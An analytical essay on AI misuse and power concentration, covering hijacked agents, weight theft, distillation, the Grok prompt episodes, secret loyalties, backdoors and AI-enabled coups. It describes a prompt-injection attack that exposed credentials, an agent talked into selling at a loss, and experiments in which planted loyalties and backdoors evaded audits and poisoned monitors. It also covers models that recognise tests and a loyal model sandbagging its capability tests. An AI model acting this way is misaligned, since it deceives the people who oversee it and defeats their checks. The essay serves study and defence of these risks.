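In one case in Anthropic's 2026 report, a Russian-speaking criminal who had extorted hotel-booking and financial companies then targeted AI companies. The attacker planted instructions in an AI vendor's automated testing system, which then exposed the credentials it held, including keys to several companies' models. The attacker immediately used the stolen keys to run further attacks, and tried similar techniques on about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. The stated aim was to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not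 yet released. According to Anthropic, the attacker tried more than a dozen ways in, and all failed.

Outsiders can sometimes exploit an AI system just by persuading it. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic put Claude in charge of an office vending machine. Employees talked it into steep discounts, and it sold metal cubes for less than they had cost. A later version did better in Anthropic's own offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation. Little was at stake in these cases, but an agent that approves refunds for a large retailer would attract customers who try harder to manipulate it.

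Responsibility for hijacking is split between the model's developer and the agent's operator. The developer can train its model to resist a known trick, which helps everyone who builds agents on that model. But only the operator can replace stolen credentials and narrow the agent's permissions. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the European Union's AI Act contains relatively little about malicious misuse of agents. The voluntary code of practice that accompanies it has extensive requirements for misuse prevention and cybersecurity, but they are for developers of general-purpose models.

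### Stolen weights

Someone who steals a model's weights and has enough chips can run the model with no filters, no account for the developer to close and no record of use on the developer's computers. The thief can also train the model further until it no longer refuses anything. The developer can call the police, warn the public and improve its security, but it cannot update or switch off the copy.

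A developer can do little once a model's weights leak. In February 2023, Meta began sharing the weights of its language model LLaMA with approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted them online. Meta could ask websites to remove copies, but people had already downloaded the weights. The consequences were mild because LLaMA was far less capable than today's models.

In 2024 researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, proposed a scale for this problem in *Securing AI Model Weights*. Each of its five security levels describes the strongest attacker that a developer's defences would probably stop:

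1. amateurs;
2. professional hackers looking for easy opportunities;
3. criminal syndicates and insiders;
4. standard operations by the leading state hacking agencies;
5. the highest-priority operations of the most capable of those agencies.

RAND expected the top level to take years of work, probably with help from governments.

Developers have set themselves security targets below the top of that scale. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted a standard meant to protect weights from criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and most insiders. It expressly excluded the most sophisticated insiders and states that made the company a particular target, which puts it at roughly RAND's third level. Google DeepMind's safety framework of February 2025 recommended the second level for models that could seriously help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and the fourth only for models able to automate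 AI research. These targets gave the least assurance against well-resourced states, which have the most to gain from stealing a frontier model and enough compute to use it.

### Distillation

A competitor can copy much of what a model does without access to its weights. In distillation, researchers send a strong model many questions, save its answers and train their own model on them. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. The answers are especially useful if they include the reasoning the model writes out before it replies, because the new model can then learn the method as well as the result. Anthropic normally hides Claude's raw reasoning from customers for this reason, though several companies have found ways to extract it.

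In September 2026 three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese companies of covertly distilling American models. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have extracted billions of tokens from these models since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's awareness. The companies allegedly used a grey market of intermediaries called "transfer stations" to get round geographical restrictions and avoid detection.

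Anthropic's figures for its own models give an idea of the scale. They come from different periods, so they do not rank the companies.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | More than 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | More than 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | More than 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
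| Xiaomi | More than 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

Reuters reported that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July 2026, and the American agencies themselves call it "legitimate and useful". This is a good defence of the technique, but it does not address the complaint about access, which Anthropic says involved false identities, stolen payment cards and thousands of fraudulent accounts.

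The stronger American claim, that distillation is the "critical core" of Chinese AI development, is harder to assess. The agencies infer it from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but the number of exchanges does not measure how much a model improved. They also list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but R1 came out in early 2025 and GPT-5 only in August that year. DeepSeek may have used GPT-5 for a later version, but the advisory does not say so. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was one factor among several. Distillation could still help explain how Moonshot came close to GPT-5 with what Epoch AI estimates was less than a tenth of the compute.

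Anthropic competes with these companies, so it has a commercial reason to object. It also objects on safety grounds, because its safeguards do not carry over to a model that someone else has distilled from Claude. In its own experiments, distillation helped a student model towards dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the exchanges it was trained on contained little about those subjects. If the student's owner then publishes the weights, criminals whom Anthropic would have banned can download a model with some of Claude's capabilities.

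Distillation can also harm the customers of the company doing it. Anthropic found that Moonshot had secretly passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, and shown the customers Claude's answers as if they came from its own Kimi model. DeepSeek did something similar, and one of the requests it relayed exposed working credentials for a Russian government database to an American company.

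A developer can slow distillation but cannot remove what another model has already learned. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts linked to Alibaba, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. The American agencies advise developers to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, but honest customers who looked suspicious would also get worse answers.

### Could the attackers have used something else?

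Attackers could probably have carried out most of the cyberattacks with open-weight models, with some loss of speed or quality. Lawfare cites an independent evaluation of Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, which came out one to two months after the American models in the comparison. It performed competitively on structured hacking tasks but was worse at finding and exploiting new flaws. Because open-weight models are only months behind, an attacker whom every developer refused could often wait for a capable one. Many of the victims in the NCSC's cases would have been vulnerable to an attacker using last year's model.

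The 2025 espionage campaign is a less certain case. A well-funded state group could have run an open-weight model on its own machines, but the open-weight models available that September were weaker, and the group would probably have needed more people. Criminals also work hard to steal access to frontier models, which suggests that they value the extra capability. But stolen access also gives them free computing and hides their identity, which they would want even if the model were no better than one they could download.

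One developer's precautions may move an attack elsewhere without preventing it, because some attackers switch models easily. Zhipu's researchers first tried to distil Fable's hacking abilities. When the safeguards made that unproductive, they turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because they judged those models' protections to be weaker.

Hijacking has little to do with centralisation. An agent built on an open-weight model can follow planted instructions just as readily, and its operator may have no developer to turn to for a fix. Centralisation matters much more to theft and covert distillation, since keeping the best systems closed gives outsiders a reason to steal what they could otherwise download. But if a thief publishes stolen weights, the result is the same as if the developer had released them from the start, except that secrecy has delayed it.

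The documented cases may also make centralised systems look more dangerous, relative to open-weight models, than they are. Anthropic could describe these operations in detail because the requests passed through its computers, whereas an attacker who runs an open-weight model on private machines leaves no such record.

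## What could the people who run a system do with it?

The people who work for a developer decide what its model learns, which instructions it receives and who may use it. A dishonest insider could therefore make the model favour the company's owner, mislead customers or serve a foreign government, without having to trick or steal it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) notes that even leading developers admit they cannot yet defend themselves against sophisticated insiders, such as employees who work with a foreign intelligence service. The publicly known cases are fairly crude. The most worrying possibility, a hidden loyalty trained into the model, is so far known only from experiments.

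### Where an insider can change a model

Much of the text used in pre-training comes from the public web. In post-training, the developer turns this predictor of text into a useful assistant by showing it examples of good answers and scoring the model's own attempts. The scores depend on the training goals, which are the developer's decisions about which behaviour to reward. Once the model is in use, the developer's software adds standing instructions about how to behave, called a system prompt, to each conversation. Filters may also block or alter particular requests.

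Companies divide these jobs differently, but the usual pattern is roughly this:

| What changes | Who can normally change it | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training data | Engineers who collect and filter it, and outsiders who plant text on the web | Data auditors, if they look at the right documents |
| Post-training data | Staff on the training teams | Colleagues who read the examples |
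| Training goals | Senior staff, through the training teams | Those teams, and users if the model breaks the developer's published rules |
| System prompt | Product engineers, usually after a colleague's review | Users, and anyone who reads the prompt if the company publishes it |
| Filters | Safety and product teams | Users, if a notice tells them |
| Access to unreleased models | Senior executives | Other staff, but hardly anyone outside |

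Outsiders can tamper with pre-training data too. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and the text later let users get past the model's safeguards. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) calls this approach "spray and pray", because the attacker cannot know whether the developer's filters will remove the text. Post-training data is mostly private, so tampering with it usually requires inside access, but an insider can study the filters first and write examples that pass them. Banerjee and Aarne also think companies probably vet post-training data less carefully.

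Editing the weights directly is easier to catch, because developers save copies throughout training and can compare them. The system prompt is the easiest thing to change, because a sentence of plain English works at once for every user, without retraining. Such a change is also the easiest to discover and undo.

### The Grok episodes

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users publicly on X, the social network Musk also owns. Three times in 2025, its answers set off a dispute about who was steering it.

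In February, users of X noticed an instruction in Grok's system prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation", which they could read because xAI had made the prompts public. As Nolan (2025) reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin confirmed the change and blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and had not asked for approval. He said that Musk had not been involved at any point. xAI reversed the change.

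At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, somebody changed Grok's prompt again, and Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, a user who asked about a baseball player's salary got an explanation of the genocide claim. The replies stopped within a few hours, and someone deleted many of them. xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day before it blamed an "unauthorized modification". Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reported that xAI admitted its review process for prompt changes "was circumvented". According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, xAI promised to publish its prompts for comment, add checks on who could edit them, and have staff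 watch for problems round the clock.

In the July episode, the new Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering questions on contested subjects, with no known change to its instructions. MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025) credits the discovery to the data scientist Jeremy Howard, who asked about Israel and Palestine and found that 54 of the 64 citations in the answer referred to Musk's views. TechCrunch reproduced the behaviour on other topics. In *Grok*, the blogger Willison (2025) reproduced it on the first attempt by asking which side Grok supported and demanding a one-word answer.

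xAI's explanation, which Willison also posted, was that Grok 4 reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own. Because it knew that xAI had made it, it then looked up what the company or Musk had said, so as to match. The company changed the prompt to stop this.

The evidence firmly establishes what Grok did. Anyone could read the February instruction, xAI confirmed the May modification, and several people independently reproduced the July searches. Who was responsible is much less clear. Only xAI's word supports the claim that Musk had no part in the February change. Newsday (2025) attributed the May change to an xAI employee, while Cheddar's *Grok chatbot focus on South African politics was unauthorized* pointed out that the company had not said who made it. Some people suspected Musk because of his preoccupation with South African racial politics, but that is weak evidence that he ordered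 the change. xAI's explanation of the July searches is plausible, and no public evidence shows that anyone told Grok 4 to consult its owner.

Musk's control over Grok was also far from complete. When Fortune asked in February whether he spread misinformation, Grok said yes.

So one person can change what a widely used chatbot tells the public, and the company's review process may not stop it. All three episodes were discovered quickly because the behaviour was obvious or the prompt was public. A more careful insider would avoid both, and undetected tampering would not be among the known cases.

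### Hidden limits and unreleased models

xAI described the Grok changes as mistakes or breaches of its rules, but Anthropic adopted a hidden change as policy. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a paragraph of the 319-page system card, a document about the model's safety, that Fable would, without telling users, give weaker help with building frontier models. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the company apologised the next day, after an outcry from researchers, and made the limits visible.

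Anthropic had said that it did not want to speed up developers whose safeguards might be weaker than its own. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* suggests a reason for the secrecy: attackers who see a refusal know that their attempt has failed, which helps them find one that works. But a visible refusal also lets honest users know when the filter has made a mistake. The essay compares the hidden limit to a model that secretly works against its user, except that here the company would be responsible rather than a fault in training. One commenter noted that Anthropic could have imposed the limit without disclosing it, and that users would have struggled to detect it.

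Howard, who had found the Grok searches, objected that Anthropic was using its best model for frontier research while hindering others who tried to do the same. Besides this advantage, controlling access gives a company a head start. Anthropic and its selected partners had Claude Mythos Preview for about two months before the public got a comparable model. An insider with bad intentions could have used those months to collect software flaws and exploit or sell them.

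Staff may also be able to use models that outsiders never see. Developers keep "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual refusals, for testing and research. An executive with access to one would not need the tricks that the attackers in the previous section used on Claude.

Internal models can also supply labour. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026. OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. An executive who could divert a tenth of Anthropic's agents to a private project would have 3,000 workers without having to persuade any employees to join. The agents would leave records, so the executive would also have to evade or control the people and systems that check those records.

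Outsiders would probably know little about how a company uses its AI internally. Pistillo and colleagues complain that companies report this use voluntarily and sporadically, and that each uses its own measures. They also quote the companies' expectation that an early advantage could compound "into a durable lead in AI itself". That expectation gives executives a commercial reason to keep a strong model in-house, even if they have no improper plan for it.

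### How a secret loyalty differs from bias and backdoors

Suppose a ministry uses an AI model to compare bids for public works, and somebody at the model's developer wants a certain construction firm to win. The crudest method is to make the model praise the firm in every comparison. An evaluator can find this bias by giving the model many bids and looking for a pattern.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off. The model might compare bids fairly until a particular phrase appears in the documents, and then recommend the firm. Ordinary tests will miss this unless they happen to include the phrase. Anthropic researchers have already planted backdoors in models with up to 13 billion weights, and found that 250 malicious documents were enough.

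A model with a full secret loyalty needs no trigger. It works out when its recommendation could decide a contract and when nobody is likely to notice, and it compares all the other bids honestly. It might also help the firm in ways nobody specified, such as leaking a competitor's price. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* places real cases on two scales: how wide a range of situations activates the loyalty, and how freely the model can choose its actions. A narrow loyalty is close to a backdoor on both scales. The agenda uses Grok 4 to illustrate what undisclosed deference to one person can look like, whether or not anyone intended it.

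Banerjee and Aarne think that whether an attack produces a backdoor or a full secret loyalty depends mainly on the model's ability, not the method of attack. The same poisoned data might produce a fixed response in a weak model and a flexible strategy in a strong one.

### From one generation to the next

A loyalty in a single model would matter less if the developer replaced that model within a year. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how the loyalty could survive the replacement. An executive has AI agents train the loyalty into a model that the company uses for its own research. That model helps to prepare its successor's training data and grade its answers, and passes the loyalty on. The successor does the same for the next model. The executive has to intervene only once, and the loyalty could eventually reach systems that governments and armies use.

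The first step is the hardest, because honest models and human staff might notice it. Later steps are easier if loyal models already do most of the work and few people check them.

Developers have moved somewhat closer to those conditions. Pistillo and colleagues report that Claude writes more than 90 per cent of the code that Anthropic adopts, and that it led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Automated monitors at Anthropic flag about 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, or one or two in every thousand, and people read about 50 of those. This means people read at most about one in a million of all transcripts. Pistillo and colleagues are mainly worried about models with aims of their own, but the same lack of human review would also make a planted loyalty harder to detect.

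People still set the broad direction of research and decide whether to release a model, so they have a chance to stop a compromised one if their tests can detect it.

### Experiments on planting and finding hidden aims

A test can miss a loyalty because the situation that triggers it never comes up. If the loyalty affects one conversation in 10,000, and an evaluator tries 1,000 conversations at random, the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^1,000, or about 10 per cent. The evaluator therefore has to guess which conversations to try. Capable models may also recognise a test and behave well during it. Pistillo and colleagues say that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish Anthropic's normal models from "Hacker-Opus", a model that researchers had trained to misbehave.

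Researchers have begun to measure the problem. In a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues, one team trained models with hidden objectives and other teams tried to find them. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that examining the model's internal workings could recover the objectives in that experiment, while direct questioning never did under realistic conditions.

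Lamerton and Roger then built what they describe as the first test models with narrow secret loyalties. They used versions of Qwen-2.5, an open-weight model, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights. Each favoured a particular politician. When a user held extreme views and acting on them would help the politician, the model encouraged the user to act, even violently. Otherwise it behaved like an ordinary assistant.

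The loyalty appeared in about 70 per cent of the conversations meant to activate it. It appeared in at most 2.5 per cent of similar conversations without the extreme views, and at most 1 per cent of those about a different politician. Larger models were no more or less reliable.

The auditors could question the models and read their answers but could not look inside. They tried five techniques, with 30 answers for each technique, and varied how much the auditor knew:

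- Auditors who knew only that a model might have a hidden objective or a secret loyalty detected nothing.
- Auditors who also knew what activated the loyalty, but not whom it favoured, still detected nothing.
- Auditors who knew the politician did better, but the best technique on any of the three models succeeded only 17 per cent of the time, or in 5 answers out of 30.

An automated auditing agent called Petri did no better at these levels of knowledge. When the researchers told it both the politician and the activating condition, it brought out the behaviour in 40 to 50 per cent of attempts. But the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70 per cent of attempts even before the researchers had trained it, so a suspicious answer did not prove tampering.

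Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate samples of 100 conversations for signs of trouble. When one conversation in eight was poisoned, it gave its highest rating to seven, five of which were poisoned. When one in 32 was poisoned, it gave that rating to three, one of which was poisoned. They argue that a single correct flag is enough to start an investigation. That is true of a small dataset, but the first sample had two false alarms among roughly 88 clean conversations, and the same rate would produce more than 20,000 in a million. The samples are too small to give a reliable rate, but a developer would need an efficient way to separate real alarms from false ones.

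A skilled attacker might also get past such a check. Banerjee and Aarne describe an experiment called Phantom Transfer, in which an AI judge was given exact details of how the attack worked and still failed to filter out the poisoned examples. An insider might instead tamper with the monitor. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites a 2026 experiment in which a few dozen poisoned examples planted a backdoor in a safety filter.

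Looking inside a model may help to find hidden behaviour, but it does not always work. *AuditBench* (2026) tested an AI investigator on 56 models with various hidden behaviours. Tools that examined a model's internals sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with tools that generated varied questions and studied the answers. Its success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. Hidden behaviours were easier to detect when models had learned them from synthetic documents rather than demonstrations, and harder to detect when models had been further trained not to confess.

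These experiments used planted behaviours that the researchers understood. Lamerton and Roger's models were also far smaller than a frontier model, and their loyalty was less reliable in unfamiliar conversations. The experiments show that a narrow loyalty can go undetected under ordinary questioning, but not that a frontier model could carry out a long secret plan.

### Could anyone get away with it?

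Davidson and colleagues largely accept that, with current systems, an insider would have to fool most of the many people who work on a frontier model. Training a model to be deceptive takes a great deal of technical work, and in 2025 they thought it would be very difficult to do this to a prominent model without anyone noticing. But they argue that automation will remove the people who might notice. Executives also have an advantage over ordinary staff because, as Banerjee and Aarne observe, they can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as a business need.

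Leaks are another obstacle. Employees talk, and the Grok changes became public within hours or days. But secrecy can last even when many people are involved. Banerjee and Aarne mention Volkswagen, which for years sold diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Outside researchers eventually exposed the fraud, so the case shows both that a large company can keep a secret for years and that the secret can still come out.

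Present models may also be too weak to carry out a hidden plan. Banerjee and Aarne say that these models lack the situational awareness, intelligence and agency for it, though they expect this could change soon. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that a sensible attacker would wait until AI can do AI research by itself, because only then could a loyalty spread through later models without further help. On this view, the absence of known cases today is little evidence that the risk will stay low. Narrow loyalties and backdoors need no elaborate planning, so the weakness of present models does not rule them out.

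Training is also unpredictable. An attacker who wanted a model to favour North Korea's leader on a few subjects might end up with one that praised dictators in general, which would give the attack away. Later training might also erase the loyalty unless the attacker taught the model to resist changes. According to the essay, the first problem is probably minor, because the loyalties planted in experiments so far have mostly stayed within their intended bounds. The second is more serious, because developers keep updating their models after release.

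The same essay argues that defenders have several advantages over an attacker. If the attacker uses AI researchers, a human still has to instruct them, and the company can monitor those messages. There are also few people whom a loyalty might plausibly serve. The essay identifies about 25 high-priority candidates, such as company leaders and senior officials, and perhaps 500 to 2,000 more if you count every insider with access to training.

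A short list of names is of limited help. Lamerton and Roger's auditors mostly failed even when they knew the name, because they also needed the activating condition. Testing 25 people against 100 possible conditions, with 20 conversations for each pair, would take 50,000 conversations. A frontier developer could probably run that many, but the right condition might not be among the 100. Monitoring instructions seems more promising, as long as the person giving them does not also control the monitoring.

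Another defence is to have models from different developers check each other's work, since one person is unlikely to have corrupted them all. It works only while several developers have models of similar ability. The essay's author thinks it more likely than not that one company will pull ahead, and its customers would then have no equally capable model to check its model's work.

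## Could control of AI let a small group take over a country?

An insider who corrupts a model gains influence over its users, but not an army or a police force. Davidson and colleagues argue in a 2025 paper that more advanced AI could supply those too. They describe AI-enabled coups, in which a small group, or even one person, seizes control of a state by using AI to do work that once needed many human supporters. They think this could happen even in an established democracy.

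The argument starts from the fact that every ruler so far has needed other people's cooperation. A president who wants to jail the opposition needs police officers to make the arrests, officials to draw up the lists, and soldiers who will at least stay in their barracks. Any of these people can refuse, stall or tell a journalist. Dictators also depend on such people, but can frighten them more.

A plotter who can replace most of the officers a coup needs with obedient machines has far fewer people to persuade. Suppose a plot needs 20 officers, and each has a 90 per cent chance of going along with it. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 go along is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. If machines replace all but three of them, the chance is 73 per cent. Real officers watch each other, so their decisions are not independent. An officer who thinks a coup has already won will probably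 not resist it, and one who expects his colleagues to defend the constitution will probably defend it too.

Davidson and colleagues consider AI that surpasses the best human experts at strategy, hacking and weapons design, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. In April 2025 they wrote that this was far beyond existing systems, but that many researchers and industry leaders thought it plausible within five or ten years. They estimated that by 2030 a company could probably afford to run millions or even billions of copies of such a system. AI has since come closer to doing the desk work, as Anthropic's use of large numbers of AI agents shows, but no army has yet replaced its infantry with robots.

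### Loyal machines and exclusive access

Davidson and colleagues use the term "singular loyalty" for AI that openly puts one leader's orders first. A secret loyalty has the same effect, but only the plotter knows about it. Leaders have reason to want an openly loyal system even when no one is planning a coup, because obedient staff are convenient.

In one of the paper's scenarios, an army buys robots in a hurry during a confrontation with a rival power. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, wants them to obey his orders. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which takes priority. Nobody needs to intend a coup at that point, but if a leader later wants one, the robots will sometimes carry out his illegal orders.

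It is hard to write a better rule. A robot that obeys only lawful orders has to work out what is lawful, and in a constitutional crisis the president, the legislature and the courts may each give a different answer. A robot that judges for itself would sometimes have to refuse a general who insists that his order is legal, and armies may be reluctant to buy such a robot. When the paper came out, military AI avoided this problem because it followed instructions and its human operators were responsible for staying within the law, but full automation removes those operators.

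A rule that AI must obey the law would also leave gaps. Building a secret loyalty into a model may not be illegal, so an AI working as an engineer that follows every lawful instruction might help an executive do it.

Loyal machines are most dangerous where a government or an army already uses them widely. Exclusive access to the best AI could be dangerous even where they are not widely used, because a plotter's opponents would lack equally good AI for planning and hacking. Davidson and colleagues expect access to the best AI to narrow, partly because they think fewer developers will be able to keep up. That has not happened so far, as several developers are still within months of each other.

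Access to models with few safeguards could also narrow inside a company. Many employees have it today because their research requires it. If AI takes over the research, they will no longer need that access, and the company will have a good safety reason to withdraw it. The chief executive could still demand access on grounds of productivity, and a head of state on grounds of national security. Outsiders might not know how large an advantage this gave them, since a model loyal to the executive could deliberately do badly on tests of its abilities.

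### Taking power by force

The paper describes four ways to stage a coup with military AI:

| Method | Likely plotter | What has to exist first |
|---|---|---|
| Give orders to systems that put one person above the law | Head of state or senior officer | Autonomous weapons in wide use |
| Activate a secret loyalty | Executive of the company whose AI designs the weapons | Autonomous weapons in wide use, and audits that missed the loyalty |
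| Hack the weapons | Small group with far better hacking AI than anyone else | Autonomous weapons in wide use, preferably with the same flaws |
| Build a new force in secret | Company executive, head of state or senior officer | AI that can design and manufacture weapons without human workers |

The first three methods do not require a fully automated army. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Hacking would be easier if one company's AI had designed most of the weapons, because a few shared flaws might expose many of them at once.

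Of the ways to take over a country, secretly building a military force would require the most advanced technology. Today a private army takes years to build and needs many workers, so a government would notice it and shut it down. Davidson and colleagues imagine a company that has replaced its staff with AI, owns factories full of general-purpose robots, and orders the robots to make thousands of small drones when the government tries to break up the company. The company would need an enormous lead in AI, and the government would have to leave the factories alone until it was too late.

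Misuse of the chain of command seems the most realistic of the four. It requires capable robots and a bad decision about whom they obey, but not superhuman hacking or undetected tampering. That decision would also be the easiest to catch, since legislators and officers could ask about it before the army bought the robots.

AI could help a military coup even if all the soldiers were human. If most officers relied on the same AI system for strategic advice, plotters could hack it and use it to tell them all at the same moment that the coup had broad support and was already over. Officers who would have resisted together might then each give up, believing that the others would not resist.

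### Dismantling checks from office

Davidson and colleagues cite a count of more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Coups have become rarer in recent decades, and political scientists now worry more about backsliding, in which a head of state works within the system to remove the checks on his power. In extreme cases, the leader eventually dissolves the legislature.

One way AI could help a small group take over is by making the state more capable. Governments have many legal powers that they rarely use because they lack the staff. Suppose a tax office can audit only one business in a hundred. It has to choose its targets carefully, and most owners can ignore it. If AI can audit every business, it will find mistakes in most of them. A president can then have the office prosecute only the owners who give money to his opponents, and each prosecution might be legal.

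AI could also replace officials who would object to a takeover, which would be most harmful in bodies meant to restrain the leader, such as electoral commissions. A leader with exclusive access to the best systems could use them to plan campaigns, look for loopholes in the constitution and spread disinformation aimed at particular voters.

Some governments are already attracted to the idea of replacing state employees with AI. Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, explains why this appeals to autocrats. Capable subordinates are dangerous to a dictator because a general who wins wars can also lead a coup, so dictators have often preferred loyal but mediocre subordinates and put up with bad government. AI seems to offer both competence and loyalty. Russia's digital development minister said in 2025 that AI could replace half of the country's officials.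 The head of the Russian broadcaster RT has said that some of its presenters do not exist and "won't get arrested". In 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years.

These are only announcements and boasts, and any government might automate an office to make it more efficient. But they show that leaders can start replacing people who might refuse orders without waiting for robot soldiers.

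In a democracy, backsliding seems more plausible than a military coup. It can begin with less advanced AI, and a leader can present each step as a reform, whereas in a coup soldiers and citizens face an obvious choice on a single day. But backsliding is slower, so voters, courts and rival parties have several chances to stop it. 80,000 Hours notes that democracies sometimes slide all the way into dictatorship, but rarely.

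### Losing influence without a coup

People could also lose control of their government without anyone seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states and economies serve people partly because they need them. Besides voting, citizens do the work, pay taxes and staff the army, so a government that ruins them also damages itself. If AI does these jobs, the government loses that reason to treat citizens well, even though they can still vote.

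The authors trace the change through three parts of the state:

- **Taxes.** Governments invest in schools and health partly because educated, healthy workers produce more revenue. If most revenue comes from AI companies, that investment no longer pays for itself.
- **Security forces.** A government cannot mistreat the families of its own soldiers and police too badly, and individual officers can refuse orders. Automated forces remove both restraints, and AI surveillance may let the state stop protests before they grow.
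- **Law.** If AI drafts, interprets and applies the law, it may become too complex for people to challenge without yet more AI.

If AI companies replace workers as the main taxpayers, a government loses less revenue from policies that cut workers' incomes. Suppose workers pay 80 per cent of all taxes, and a government is considering a policy that would cut their incomes, and so their taxes, by a tenth. The government would lose 8 per cent of its revenue. If AI companies paid 90 per cent of taxes and workers only 10 per cent, it would lose 1 per cent. A decent government would still reject the policy, but one indifferent to workers would have much less reason to.

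Political scientists have studied something similar in "rentier states", whose governments get most of their money from oil or other resources rather than from taxes. These governments tend to be less accountable to their people. Kulveit and colleagues contrast them with South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments needed an educated workforce. In the authors' view, investment in education helped bring about democracy there two generations later.

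Norway is a reason for caution about comparing income from AI with income from oil. It has been rich in oil for half a century and is still a democracy, probably because its institutions were strong before it found oil. A well-established democracy might likewise survive a shift to taxing AI. But although Norway's government depends less on its citizens' taxes, it still needs them to run its hospitals, police its streets and serve in its army, so its example doesn't show what would happen if a state needed its citizens for almost nothing.

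In this account, people could lose influence over their country without any bad actor seizing control. A company that keeps people in charge of decisions may lose customers to one that hands them to AI, and a state may fear falling behind its rivals if it does the same. Elections might continue while politicians ask AI which laws to pass and how to write them. People could be richer than before, with less crime and better services, but have little say in what happens next. In the worst case, they would be unable to get basic necessities.

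The outcome may also differ from a coup in that there might be no small group in charge. Kulveit and colleagues think much of the power could pass to AI systems and to institutions that nobody really steers. Their argument is theoretical, and the part about states is hard to test until AI has replaced far more workers. Forecasts of when that will happen are unreliable. In a survey that 80,000 Hours cites, AI researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that AI could do all human tasks by 2047, and a 50 per cent chance that all occupations would be automated by 2116, almost 70 years later.

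Gradual change would nevertheless make a deliberate seizure of power easier, because a general strike cannot paralyse a country that runs without its workers. Davidson and colleagues make the same point about taxation. Hadshar, a co-author of the paper, stressed both gradual change and coups in a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi. In her profile for 80,000 Hours, Hadshar adds that people may lose the ability to understand what is happening and to act together. She reports that experts disagree about whether seizures of power, economic forces or the loss of these abilities matters most.

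### What do the probabilities mean?

Torges (2026) estimates a chance of about 23 per cent that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling humanity's future, meaning that they can choose the long-run direction of civilisation and nobody can remove them. He gave this estimate in November 2026 in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, written for Forethought, the research organisation that published the paper on coups.

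The estimate assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, arrives by the end of the century. It also assumes that someone solves the alignment problem in time, so that AI reliably does what its controllers intend. Cases where AI escapes human control are excluded because no small group of humans would then be in charge. *Extreme power concentration a map and research directions* makes the related point that AI which reliably obeys its operators gives them immense power.

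The overall probability of this outcome therefore depends on how likely the conditions are. Someone who thinks superintelligence has a 60 per cent chance of arriving, and a 50 per cent chance of being aligned if it does, would put the overall probability at 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.23, or about 7 per cent.

Torges's 23 per cent is not the probability of a coup. It excludes gradual disempowerment and cases where a dictator seizes one country but never dominates the others. It includes cases where an autocrat who already rules his country overtakes the democracies in AI. Torges gives that route, which requires no domestic takeover, a probability of 2 to 10 per cent. He added the midpoints of such ranges to reach his total, so this route accounts for about 6 of the 23 percentage points.

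Torges acknowledges that the figures are rough. He based the ranges on gut estimates and a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. The estimates for almost every route also depend on his assumption of a roughly 70 per cent chance that one country gains a decisive advantage over the rest of the world. Lowering that chance to 35 per cent would cut the total nearly in half.

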